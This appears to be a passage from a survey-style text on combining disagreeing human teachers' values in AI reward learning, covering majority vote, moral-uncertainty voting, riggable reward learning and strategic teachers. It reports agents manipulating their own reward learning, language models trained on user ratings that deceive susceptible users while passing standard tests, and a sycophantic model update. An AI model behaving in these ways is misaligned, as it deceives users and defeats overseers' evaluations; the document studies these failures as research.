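Two papers from 2026 examine what happens to minority views before a reward model is trained. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 online posts that were each labelled by three people as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. The researchers trained a language model on the majority labels and tested it on 1,892 posts. It was right on 80% of the posts where the raters agreed and 58% of those where they didn't. On the disputed posts, only 29% of its predictions matched the minority rater's label.

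Some of the fall in accuracy comes from the scoring method if a prediction counts as correct only when it matches the majority, because agreeing with the third rater counts as a mistake. The model's confidence is more worrying. It averaged 71% when the model was wrong about posts that raters had split between "hate speech" and "offensive". The majority labels had hidden the raters' disagreement.

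Muhumuza and colleagues also tried keeping the minority's labels. Training on the proportion of votes for each label made almost no difference to accuracy. They also trained a separate output for each rater and averaged the outputs. This reduced confidence on those errors to about 50%, but accuracy on disputed posts fell to 55% and the share of minority predictions hardly changed. The averaging may have removed the minority views that the separate outputs had preserved.

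The minority raters may not have been careless. Raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels, and in 58% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, more than half of all the words the pair highlighted were shared. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that they read the post properly but drew the line in different places, though three raters are too few to be sure. The study didn't test reward models, so its relevance to them is a plausible guess.

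*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked at what is lost when raters must pick a single winner. Asked when Malaysia became independent, someone thinking of Malaya would say 1957, and someone thinking of the federation that added Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore would say 1963. If a rater has to choose between these answers, the comparison given to the reward model doesn't record that the losing answer was also acceptable.

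The researchers asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge chatbot replies to 107 prompts on sensitive local subjects. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three replies as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority. Picking one winner per prompt made the replies in position A look far more popular, with 57 wins against 36 for B and 14 for C. But majorities accepted similar numbers of replies in each position, with 79 for A, 80 for B and 73 for C.

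The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it may seem. Participants accepted 65% of all the replies they saw. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The result does show that people often find several answers acceptable and that forcing them to choose one hides this. Learning whether the answers reflect different ways of seeing the question requires reading the participants' written reasons, some of which referred to local or cultural considerations.

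Both studies concern what Baum calls measurement. No method of combining views can recover a judgement that the designer never recorded.

### The case for majority rule

Despite these losses, a designer may have good reasons to let the majority decide. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that always gives a verdict or a tie, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single change of mind break a tie. Anyone who wants to protect a minority therefore has to give some votes extra weight or make one option harder to choose. Majority rule also corrects slips, as the example of five teachers showed, and prevents people from gaining influence by claiming to feel strongly. The father, for example, may be very sure about what is good for his son and still be wrong.

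The main objection is that equal votes can be unfair when people have unequal stakes. If five adults in the house all want their things quickly, they can outvote the father every day, and every fall will happen to his child. People can reasonably accept losing a vote when they expect to win others, but he can't expect to win while the same five people want the same thing.

The result also depends on who votes. Well-off students are a majority of the admissions chatbot's customers, but they might not be a majority of everyone who needs advice about college. A defender of majority rule can reasonably answer that the designer should include the people affected and should decide some questions without a vote, for instance by forbidding the robot to risk injuring a child in order to work faster. But the designer then needs a justification for those limits other than the vote, since the five adults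 might well vote against them. Majority rule is easier to defend when everyone in the house has about the same amount to lose, as when they choose which shelf the robot should put the clean mugs on.

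## Can the agent act well without settling the disagreement?

The robot can store the woman's −2 and the father's −50 in separate reward functions and combine them only when it has to choose a route. It can take only one route, so some rule has to determine how much each view counts. The designer can inspect that rule and change it later without asking the teachers everything again.

### Giving each moral view its share

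*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) describes an agent designed for people who aren't sure which moral theory is right. Each theory has a reward function and a credence, which is the probability that the theory is correct. The designer sets the credences in advance, and they add up to 1.

The simplest rule multiplies each theory's reward by its credence and adds the results. This works only if the rewards share a unit, and moral theories lack one just as people do. When Ecoffet and Lehman multiplied all the deontological scores by ten, the agent behaved differently, although deontology still favoured the same acts. They therefore adopt a principle of proportional say, under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the scale of its reward, and base two voting methods on it.

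In Nash voting, a separate program represents each theory and receives the same budget of votes for a whole run of the task. At every step, each program votes for or against each action, and larger votes use up more of its budget. The agent multiplies each program's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. The programs train against each other, ideally until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no program could do better under its own theory by changing only its own votes.

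Variance voting leaves no room for tactics, because a formula calculates the votes. The vote of theory i for action a in state s is

Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward that the theory predicts if the agent takes action a. The term μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions, and σᵢ measures how widely Qᵢ typically spreads around that average across all the situations the agent meets. Doubling a theory's rewards doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the vote stays the same.

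The predictions in Qᵢ must assume that the agent will keep following the compromise. In one test, the agent could stop a runaway trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but only after lying to his guard. When Ecoffet and Lehman used a standard learning method, the utilitarian votes for lying were too high, because the method assumed that utilitarianism would also win the next vote. The agent often lied to the guard and then didn't push the man, so it broke a rule without helping anyone.

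### The trolley experiments

The basic test is a grid version of the trolley problem. A trolley is heading for X people (X varied between 1 and 10), and the agent can divert it onto a track where one person is standing. The utilitarian reward falls by 1 for each person harmed. The deontological reward falls by 1 if the agent diverts the trolley and doesn't change if the agent lets it run on.

With Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence prevailed however many people were on the track. Each program used all its votes on the only decision it faced, whether the difference was one life or nine. When each run contained two trolley problems and the number of people in the second wasn't revealed in advance, the programs saved some votes if little was at stake in the first. The outcome then depended partly on the stakes. With variance voting, the stakes affected the outcome even when there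 was only one problem.

Variance voting has a different weakness. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action with a utilitarian score of −300 and a deontological score of −10. The agent never chose it under either theory, but adding it often changed the agent's choice between the other two actions. The table shows why. Its figures are not from the paper but follow from the formula if the agent makes one decision and X is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1 to 10.

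| People on the track | Utilitarian credence needed to divert the trolley | The same, with the doomsday action available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 37% | 78% |

The doomsday action spreads out the utilitarian scores much more than the deontological ones. Dividing the utilitarian scores by this larger spread weakens the utilitarian vote on everything else. A designer could delete any action that every theory ranks last, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend this to more complex cases.

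The same calculation shows that a theory's influence depends on the agent's other experience. If X were always 10, each theory's votes on the two original actions would be plus or minus its credence. The theory with the larger credence would then always win, as in Nash voting.

A third test offered a middle option. With X people in danger, the agent could push the large man (−1 for utilitarianism, −4 for deontology), divert the trolley towards two people (−2 and −1) or do nothing (−X and 0). Nash voting almost never chose to divert, because each program put its whole budget on its favourite option. Variance voting diverted the trolley when the credences were similar. In the simplified calculation, an agent with equal credences diverts the trolley when X is at least four.

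| Property | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| A theory gains influence when more is at stake | Not in a single decision | Yes |
| Can choose a middle option | Rarely | Yes |
| Never rejects an action that every theory prefers | Probably not | Yes |
| Ignores irrelevant options | Yes in the test, but no proof | No |

Arrow's theorem shows that no voting method of this kind can have every desirable property, so a designer has to decide which failure would do the least damage. The evidence on Nash voting is also weaker, because Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once and Nash voting often didn't settle into a stable equilibrium.

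Picking a theory at random, in proportion to credence, is risky because the agent may act on a very unlikely theory. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours shutting down the internet forever. If the agent draws a new theory at every step, the chance that it will try to do so within 1,000 steps is about 63%.

### When the voters are people

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that designers could set the credences by surveying the people concerned. The credences would then measure how many people hold each view, but a view held by 5% of people doesn't necessarily have a 5% chance of being correct. A person's right to be heard also doesn't depend on how likely their view is to be correct, whereas designers have no reason to give a refuted theory a vote.

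Losing a vote also does not harm a theory. Scaling each theory's scores to the same typical spread is reasonable if no common unit exists. But applying this method to people's scores has the same drawback as rescaling everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1.

The result of a vote can also depend on how the theories are counted. Suppose each theory's budget equalled its credence, and a vote used up the square of its size. With 60% credence, utilitarianism could have a vote of √0.6, or 0.77, against 0.63 for deontology with 40%. If a philosopher then split deontology into two versions, with 20% each and the same view of the trolley, their votes could total 2 × √0.2, or 0.89, and outweigh utilitarianism's. Ecoffet and Lehman prevent this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence. With teachers, someone still has to decide whether the toddler's two parents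 count as one voter or two.

Finally, a program can calculate a theory's votes because somebody has written the theory as a reward function. Nobody has done this for the teachers, so the designer first has to learn a reward function for each one.

### One reward function per demonstrator

Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, combine demonstrations with comparisons to do this. Their method works as follows:

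1. Inverse reinforcement learning produces a separate reward function from each demonstrator's recordings.
2. The agent trains on a weighted sum of these functions. At first it treats all sets of non-negative weights, up to a fixed total size, as equally likely, and uses their average.
3. It shows a person two recordings of its own behaviour, chosen so that either answer would rule out many possible weights.
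4. It updates its beliefs about the weights by Bayes' rule, using the usual choice formula, and returns to training.

In the first experiment, Emergency, six people are lost on a small grid that also contains a fire extinguisher. The task reward is for time spent at the extinguisher. The demonstrations came from a program that rescued people, and a simulated judge always preferred the recording with more rescues, using firefighting only to break ties. After 25 comparisons, the MORAL agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. An agent that learned a single reward model from 1,000 comparisons saved 5.62 people but spent only about 12 steps at the extinguisher. This second agent had neither the demonstrations nor the task reward, so MORAL had an advantage.

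Emergency has only one demonstrator, but the second experiment, Delivery, has two who disagree. One helps people in need, the other cleans dirty tiles, and both avoid breaking vases. The agent also has packages to deliver. The researchers set a simulated judge to prefer a particular ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning, such as 3:1:1, and tried every ratio made from the numbers 1 to 3. In most cases the agent came close to the ratio after 25 comparisons. It broke more vases when deliveries had more weight, because the hand-written delivery reward didn't account for vases.

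Peschl and colleagues then left out the delivery reward and had the judge always prefer the recording with more broken vases. The agent still learned to break fewer vases, because both demonstrators' reward functions discouraged breakages, so no sum of the two with non-negative weights could reward them. This prevents a malicious judge from overriding what the demonstrators have in common, but it would also prevent a good judge from correcting their shared faults. For example, if both demonstrators squeezed past toddlers, the judge's answers could not teach the robot to go round them.

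MORAL therefore keeps the demonstrators' views apart, but whoever answers the questions decides between them. Peschl and colleagues state that this stage needs a single expert, and in their experiments a formula gave the answers. If the woman on the sofa answered, the robot might learn the father's values perfectly and then give them almost no weight. If she and the father took turns, the update would treat them as one inconsistent person. Replacing one answer in ten with a random one moved the agent noticeably further from the desired ratio. However, 25 questions are few enough for the two of them to discuss and answer together.

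### Teachers who expect different things

In all these methods, the weights stay the same unless somebody changes them. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows that fixed weights can be a mistake when people disagree about facts as well as values. He considers two people who choose a policy for a shared machine before it starts work. The policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other, where each judges by his or her own beliefs. When the two share the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, in line with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. When their beliefs differ, each person's weight has to change as the machine observes the world:

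current weight = starting weight × the probability that this person gave to what the machine has observed

Suppose a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet.

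With equal starting weights of 0.5, seeing a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.45 and Bob's to 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, splitting it scores (0.45 + 0.05) × 20 = 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5, so Alice gets the cake. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves that no fixed weights could produce this bet. With fixed weights, the robot always splits the cake if Alice's share of the weight is between one third and two thirds, and always gives her all of it if her share is higher.

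Suppose that after the woman and the father discuss how often a pass causes a fall, she still says one in 50 and he still says one in ten. Each clean pass multiplies her weight by 0.98 and his by 0.9. If they start equal, she has about 70% of the total weight after ten clean passes and 85% after twenty. A fall on the next pass would bring her back to about 52%. Each clean pass therefore makes the robot give more weight to her liking for speed as well as to her estimate.

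Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built such an agent for a grid that represents a frozen lake. One person wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves would always succeed. The other wanted goal 2 and believed the agent would slip on a fifth of its moves. The agent set off for goal 2. After eight successful moves in a row, which the second person would have thought only about 17% likely, it turned towards goal 1. On ice that really was slippery, the first slip reduced the first person's weight to zero.

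The researchers also calculated what the second person, who lost out, expected at each moment. That person's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. Someone in that position may want to withdraw from the agreement, even though it looked like a good deal at the start.

A more basic objection is that the deal looks good only because somebody is wrong about the odds. If the cake is equally likely to be red or green, the bet is worth 15 to each person, and splitting the cake would have given both of them 20. A robot that knew the true odds would be letting Alice and Bob choose the worse option. A defender can reply that nobody knows the true odds in advance, and that two companies sharing a machine may prefer a bet to no agreement. I think this reply works for companies, but not for the father. The son's safety shouldn't count for less because his father is bad at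 estimating how often children fall.

Critch lists further limits. The theorem assumes that each person knows what the other believes and still disagrees. It also doesn't establish which starting weights are fair, since a policy that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal too. Critch adds that the agent behaves as if it were unsure which of two worlds it was in. In one, Alice's beliefs are true and her utility function is the correct one to pursue, and in the other, the same is true of Bob's. This resembles the hidden ethical fact of Abel and colleagues, but Critch calls the link between beliefs and values a fiction introduced by the mathematics. In the robot's case, a clean pass gives it no evidence about whether speed matters more than a child's fright.

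### Predicting each person's verdict

A model can also learn to predict each teacher's judgements without deciding between them. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators, who often disagreed, had labelled for five kinds of moral value, such as care and loyalty. It compared a language model that did not use the annotators' identities with two versions that did. The smaller version added three numbers per annotator, which recorded how readily that person used each label. The larger one learned a separate way of reading the text for each person.

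On a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, where 100 is perfect, the ordinary model scored 62.6 at predicting individual labels. The smaller version scored 66.8 and the larger one 72.8. Much of what looks like noise in pooled labels is therefore predictable once the model is told whose labels they are. However, some of that predictability may come from annotators' habits of using one label more than another, and the annotators were identifying the values a tweet expressed, which is different from judging whether an act was right. Each annotator had also labelled about a seventh of the tweets on average, or roughly 5,000, and the father is unlikely to judge that many recordings of a robot in a corridor.

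### Choosing the voting rule later

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a pipeline that needs much less data from each person. It first learns a small set of basic reward functions from a large group, so that a weighted sum of them can approximate anyone's preferences. It then has to learn only a few weights for each new person, and Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough.

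The personal reward models act as a jury. A language model proposes several responses, each reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The designer can replace the voting rule without retraining anything. When people's values change, the designer gathers a few comparisons from new participants and adds their models to the jury, without changing the basic functions.

Keeping the voting rule separate makes its effects easy to see. In the earlier example of 100 teachers, crawling past won under the Borda count, although 55 teachers ranked squeezing past first. Freedman's main rule, instant-runoff voting, eliminates the option with the fewest first places until one option has a majority. Squeezing past already has a majority here, so it wins at once. She chose this rule because language models produce many near-copies of a response, and these don't change the result.

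Freedman tested the pipeline on simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and reports that both the voting rule and the make-up of the jury could substantially change the outcome. Because the annotators were simulated, the test can't show how well a few weights capture real people. The basic functions are fixed, so if nobody in the original group cared whether children were frightened, there may be no combination of weights that represents a later juror who does. Jurors can also choose only among the responses the language model proposes.

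### Lower reward where teachers diverge

An agent can treat disagreement as a warning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight when annotators' scores for the same action vary widely, or when several copies of the agent's value estimate differ. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. However, the three annotators were synthetic, and the method treats differences between their scores as a sign that the reward is unreliable, not as a moral dispute.

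When applied to ethics, the idea needs care with negative rewards. If the designer multiplies the two adults' average penalty of −26 by 0.1 because they disagree so much, it shrinks to −2.6, which is slightly too small to keep the robot from entering the corridor and squeezing past the child. Subtracting a fixed amount for disagreement would keep the robot away from the child, but would also discourage contested acts of kindness, such as helping a stranger whom half the teachers would leave alone.

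### The Jiminy advisor

Numbers don't show why stakeholders disagree, and the reasons sometimes resolve the disagreement. The Jiminy advisor, an earlier design that Alcaraz drew on for his self-driving taxi, represents each stakeholder by a set of norms and the arguments that follow from them. It tries three ways to resolve a conflict, in order.

The advisor first compares the stakeholders' arguments. If the father objects that the robot will frighten his son, and the woman answers that the boy is at nursery, her argument defeats his. If the conflict remains, the advisor pools the stakeholders' norms and knowledge, which can produce an argument that none of them had alone. The woman may hold that the robot must never frighten a child, and the father may know that its motor frightens his son. Together these imply the robot should keep away from the boy. If both steps fail, the advisor falls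 back on a rule about whose view takes precedence in the present context, such as the father's on his son's fears and the woman's on her own health.

The last step does settle the disagreement, but only for one kind of situation, and people can read the rule and object to it. Somebody has to write these rules, and that will be hardest where two stakeholders each have a strong claim.

### When waiting also does harm

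Suppose the woman is having an asthma attack, and the robot meets the toddler in the corridor while bringing her inhaler. The table shows the harm of each option according to each adult's reward function, including the harm of delaying the inhaler. For simplicity, both functions use the same unit.

| Option | Harm by the woman's view | Harm by the father's view |
|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 1 | 12 |
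| Crawl past | 3 | 5 |
| Go round | 8 | 4 |

Stopping for a minute to ask which view to follow would add 10 to the harm by her view and 4 by his. If told to follow hers, the robot would squeeze past, for a total harm of 11, and if told to follow his, it would go round, for a total of 8. Crawling past without asking is better by both views. If each answer is equally likely, knowing the answer would reduce the average harm from 4 to 2.5, so asking makes sense only if the delay adds less than 1.5 on average.

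A cautious rule has to count standing still as an option with its own harm. A robot that waits for the adults to agree will stand in the doorway while the woman struggles to breathe. The limit also matters. A robot that avoids any option with a harm above 7 by either view will crawl past, but with a limit of 4 it would have no permitted route.

Compromise works here because there is a good middle option. With equal credences, variance voting also chooses crawling, whereas Nash voting would tend to favour squeezing past or going round as soon as one view had slightly more credence. But suppose the corridor is so narrow that crawling takes as long as going round and frightens the child as much as squeezing past, giving harms of 8 and 12. A robot that always took the middle course would still crawl, even though crawling would be at least as bad as either alternative on both views.

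The adults could also discuss the inhaler before an emergency, when a long argument would do no harm, and give the robot their answer. For emergencies they didn't foresee, the robot needs a voting rule it can apply at once. Afterwards, it should tell both adults what it did and whose view it overruled.

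## Can the agent or a teacher manipulate what is learned?

Suppose the designer has told the robot to adopt whichever adult's score it hears first, and the robot already knows what each adult would say. With the woman's −2 for squeezing past the toddler, it can take the corridor. With the father's −50, it has to go through the dining room, for a lower return. If asking takes no time, the robot gets a higher return by asking the woman, so it asks her. This follows the designer's instructions but lets the robot choose its own reward function.

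### The child who asks one parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while already pursuing it. In the main example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor, and decides which by asking one parent and adopting whatever goal that parent names. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor one gives 1, because success is easier in banking. Whether the child can steer the answer depends on what it knows about its parents.

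| What the child knows | Chance of "banker" if it asks its mother | Chance of "banker" if it asks its father |
|---|---|---|
| The parents always agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| Each parent answers independently, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% |

In the first case the right career is already a fact about the family, and the child can learn it by asking either parent. In the third case the child asks its mother and collects 10, so it learns nothing.

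The second case is less safe than the first, although it looks equally safe. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's career depends on which of them it asks. Only the child's ignorance of what each parent would say prevents it from manipulating the outcome. If it overhears its mother recommending banking, it can guarantee the easier goal by asking her, whereas asking its father leaves a 50% chance of the harder one.

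### Riggable and influenceable learning

A history, h, is everything the agent does and observes from start to finish. Once the history is complete, a learning process, ρ, gives each candidate reward function R a probability, P(R | h, ρ). The agent scores each history by the reward functions it ends up with, so it may have an incentive to influence which ones it learns.

A process is uninfluenceable if the environment fixes the reward function and the agent can only find out about it. Write μ for a possible environment and ξ for the agent's initial beliefs about which environment it is in. There must be some rule η, linking environments to reward functions, for which

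P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The history appears on the right only as evidence about the environment. In the second case of the parents example, no such rule exists. If the mother says "banker", the child is certain of banking, although the father might have said "doctor". The rule must therefore assign banking to families where the mother favours banking and the father favours medicine. But a child who hears "doctor" from its father is certain of medicine, so the rule must also assign medicine to those same families, and it cannot assign both.

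Unriggability is a weaker property. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities, and let g be whatever has happened so far. A process is unriggable if, for every g, the sum

Σ_h P(h | g, π, ξ) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The agent may change which reward function it learns in a particular case, but it can't shift the average it expects. This is close to the conservation of expected ethics that Armstrong had proposed in 2015. The second case satisfies it, because the average is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks. The third case is riggable.

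A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it is considering. Suppose that asking the mother in the third case lowers the child's score by 1 point, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking its father. Yet asking its father would have scored higher for either career, with 10 instead of 9 for a future banker and 1 instead of 0 for a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of this kind. They also prove that, for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy accept one.

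### Playing chess to lose

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. In another of the paper's examples, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the coin lands, the agent can press a switch so that it is rewarded if the other side wins instead. Whether or not it presses the switch, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent presses the switch and then plays to lose.

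Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the paper's main theorem is a partial converse. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process produces the same average reward function after every history, provided the designer allows a large enough set of possible environments.

The construction can require odd reward functions. For the independent parents, one version works as follows:

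- If both would say "banker", the reward is 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function.
- If both would say "doctor", the two functions swap places.
- If they would disagree, the reward is half of each.

When the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of the two possible rewards equals the banker function, so the child behaves as before. But in a family where both parents favour banking, the constructed reward penalises the child for succeeding as a doctor, which neither parent asked for. The theorem also applies to the chess agent, which would still play to lose. A process can therefore be formally uninfluenceable and still reward the wrong thing, if the rule linking environments to rewards isn't the one the designer intended.

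### What would the teacher have said?

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process. Suppose the designer tells an agent to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can manipulate this by writing the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing a note, because its note is no evidence of what that reward would have been.

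In general, the designer picks a default policy, π, and the agent uses the reward function that it would have learned by following that policy:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The agent remains free to act differently. What it does can help it work out the answer but can't change the answer.

The researchers tested this in a small grid world. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies one step north of the agent, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies one step south. The father stands one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east, and each step costs 0.1. The standard agent treats both goals as equally likely until it asks somebody. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so its correct goal is whatever she would say. Both agents learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action by trial and error. The table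 gives the value of the best policy for each agent.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
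| Always the same, but unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In both rows, the standard agent could have predicted the answer. In the first, it still walks over to hear the answer, because its reward function changes only when it hears it. In the second, it avoids the answer, because hearing it would leave only the goal with a reward of 1.

The experiment shows these faults clearly, but not that the remedy would be easy to use. The researchers defined the mother's answer as correct, so the counterfactual agent was bound to do at least as well by that standard. They also gave it accurate beliefs about what the parents might say, whereas a real robot would have to predict an answer that nobody gave.

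Before the robot starts work, the designer must choose the default policy, and with it the teacher whose answer counts. The designer must also define "asking" and "parent" in terms the robot can apply, or the robot may find something easier that technically qualifies. The choice of default also affects how good the answer is. If the default is that nobody switches the robot on, the father's hypothetical answer is one he would give without ever having seen it steer. A better default might be to show him a fixed set of recordings and then ask him.

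The larger drawback of an unriggable learning process is that teachers can no longer freely revise what they teach. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. But people need to modify it because they notice mistakes late and because circumstances change, as when a toddler grows up. The paper leaves open whether a process can be almost unriggable and still easy to correct.

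### Training on users' approval

The shopping chatbots trained on immediate feedback learned to mislead their customers, and a company that trains a model on its users' ratings risks teaching it to do the same.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom would approve of replies that were bad for them. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the models learned to treat them differently and to behave appropriately with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found little or no change. A test that resembles conversations with the other 98% of users wouldn't trigger the behaviour.

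Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to prevent this. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better, but in one task a booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to talk customers out of booking instead.

The researchers simulated all the users and gave them their weaknesses, so the experiment shows what training on such ratings can produce, but not how often this happens. Williams and colleagues also point out that paid raters are harder to single out, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

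A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Test results before release looked good and the users who tried the model liked it, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The case supports the general worry about using approval as a reward, but it isn't evidence that the model picked out susceptible users, and it can't show how much the ratings contributed because several things changed at once.

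Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those flagged as moderate or severe received a thumbs-up more often than average.

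Users choose whether to leave a rating, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so the comparison can't show that users liked the worrying part. The study also doesn't show that training on ratings caused the behaviour, but it suggests that a company couldn't rely on users' ratings to remove it. Sharma and colleagues note that the ratings may partly reflect a genuine wish to let somebody else decide, in which case even users who rate honestly could favour a model that takes over their moral judgements.

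### When a teacher exaggerates

Teachers can manipulate the result too. A strategic teacher, unlike a mistaken one, deliberately misreports what she thinks because she expects to get more of what she wants that way.

Suppose three people each say how many centimetres away from the toddler the robot should stay. The woman wants 20, a nurse wants 40 and the father wants 90. Each likes the result less the further it is from their own figure.

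| Reports (woman, nurse, father) | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 90 (all honest) | 50 | 40 |
| 20, 40, 210 | 90 | 40 |
| 0, 40, 210 | 83 | 40 |

Under averaging, the father gets exactly the distance he wants by claiming to want 210. If the woman expects this, she has a reason to report 0, which gives him a reason to go higher still. Under the median, which is the middle report, neither of them gains by lying. The father could change the result only by reporting a figure below 40, which would bring the robot closer to his son. The nurse already has the distance she prefers.

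The median achieves this because it doesn't depend on how far the other reports are from it. The result would still be 40 if the father wanted 400 because his son had just come home from an operation. A rule that took the strength of his concern into account would also give him a reason to overstate it.

Teachers can also exaggerate through comparisons. In the earlier example of 100 teachers, standard training ranked crawling past the toddler first, although 55 teachers preferred squeezing past. If 36 of those 55 pretended to like crawling least, squeezing past would have the highest Borda score, by 110 to 109. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests using rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda. A rule that picks the option that beats every other by majority would choose squeezing past if everyone answered honestly, so those 36 would have no reason to lie, though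 other teachers might in other cases.

A teacher can also pretend to oppose something she doesn't care about. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two teachers that fits the corridor well. The woman cares only about speed and the father only about gentleness. One way of passing scores 1/2 on both, and the other scores 3/4 on speed and 0 on gentleness. If both teachers are honest, the first way has the higher total, 1 against 3/4. If the woman claims to dislike gentleness as much as she likes speed, her false score cancels the father's and the second way has the higher total, so she gains 1/4 and he loses 1/2.

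### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite limit

A rule is strategyproof if no teacher can get a result she likes better by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a limit on rules that pick one winner from people's rankings. When at least three options can win and people may rank the options in any order, such a rule is strategyproof only if one person always gets her favourite.

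The median is an exception because it requires preferences like those in the distance example, which excludes many possible rankings. Majority voting between two options is another exception because there is no third option. Rules that use chance allow a few more possibilities. For example, the robot could pick a teacher at random and do what she prefers. No teacher would then have a reason to lie, but the robot would sometimes act on the most extreme teacher's view.

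*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to demonstrations. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot helps one person whose reward function it has to learn, and she wants to teach it well because they share a goal. With several people, the robot pursues the sum of their rewards while each person cares about her own, so one of them may gain by giving a misleading demonstration.

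The researchers show how to compute a misleading demonstration. A common form of inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward function whose behaviour matches the average of the demonstrations. A strategic demonstrator therefore multiplies the behaviour she wants by the number of demonstrators and subtracts what the others have shown. The father's 210 comes from the same calculation, 3 × 90 − (20 + 40). In their grid world, a computer found the best misleading demonstration very quickly, so designers can't count on manipulation being too hard to compute.

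### Making lies expensive

Fickinger and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from work that matters to the demonstrator, an arrangement they call collegial. If the father has to carry his own dinner past his son for a week, he has to do a lot of extra walking to pretend that nobody should come within two metres.

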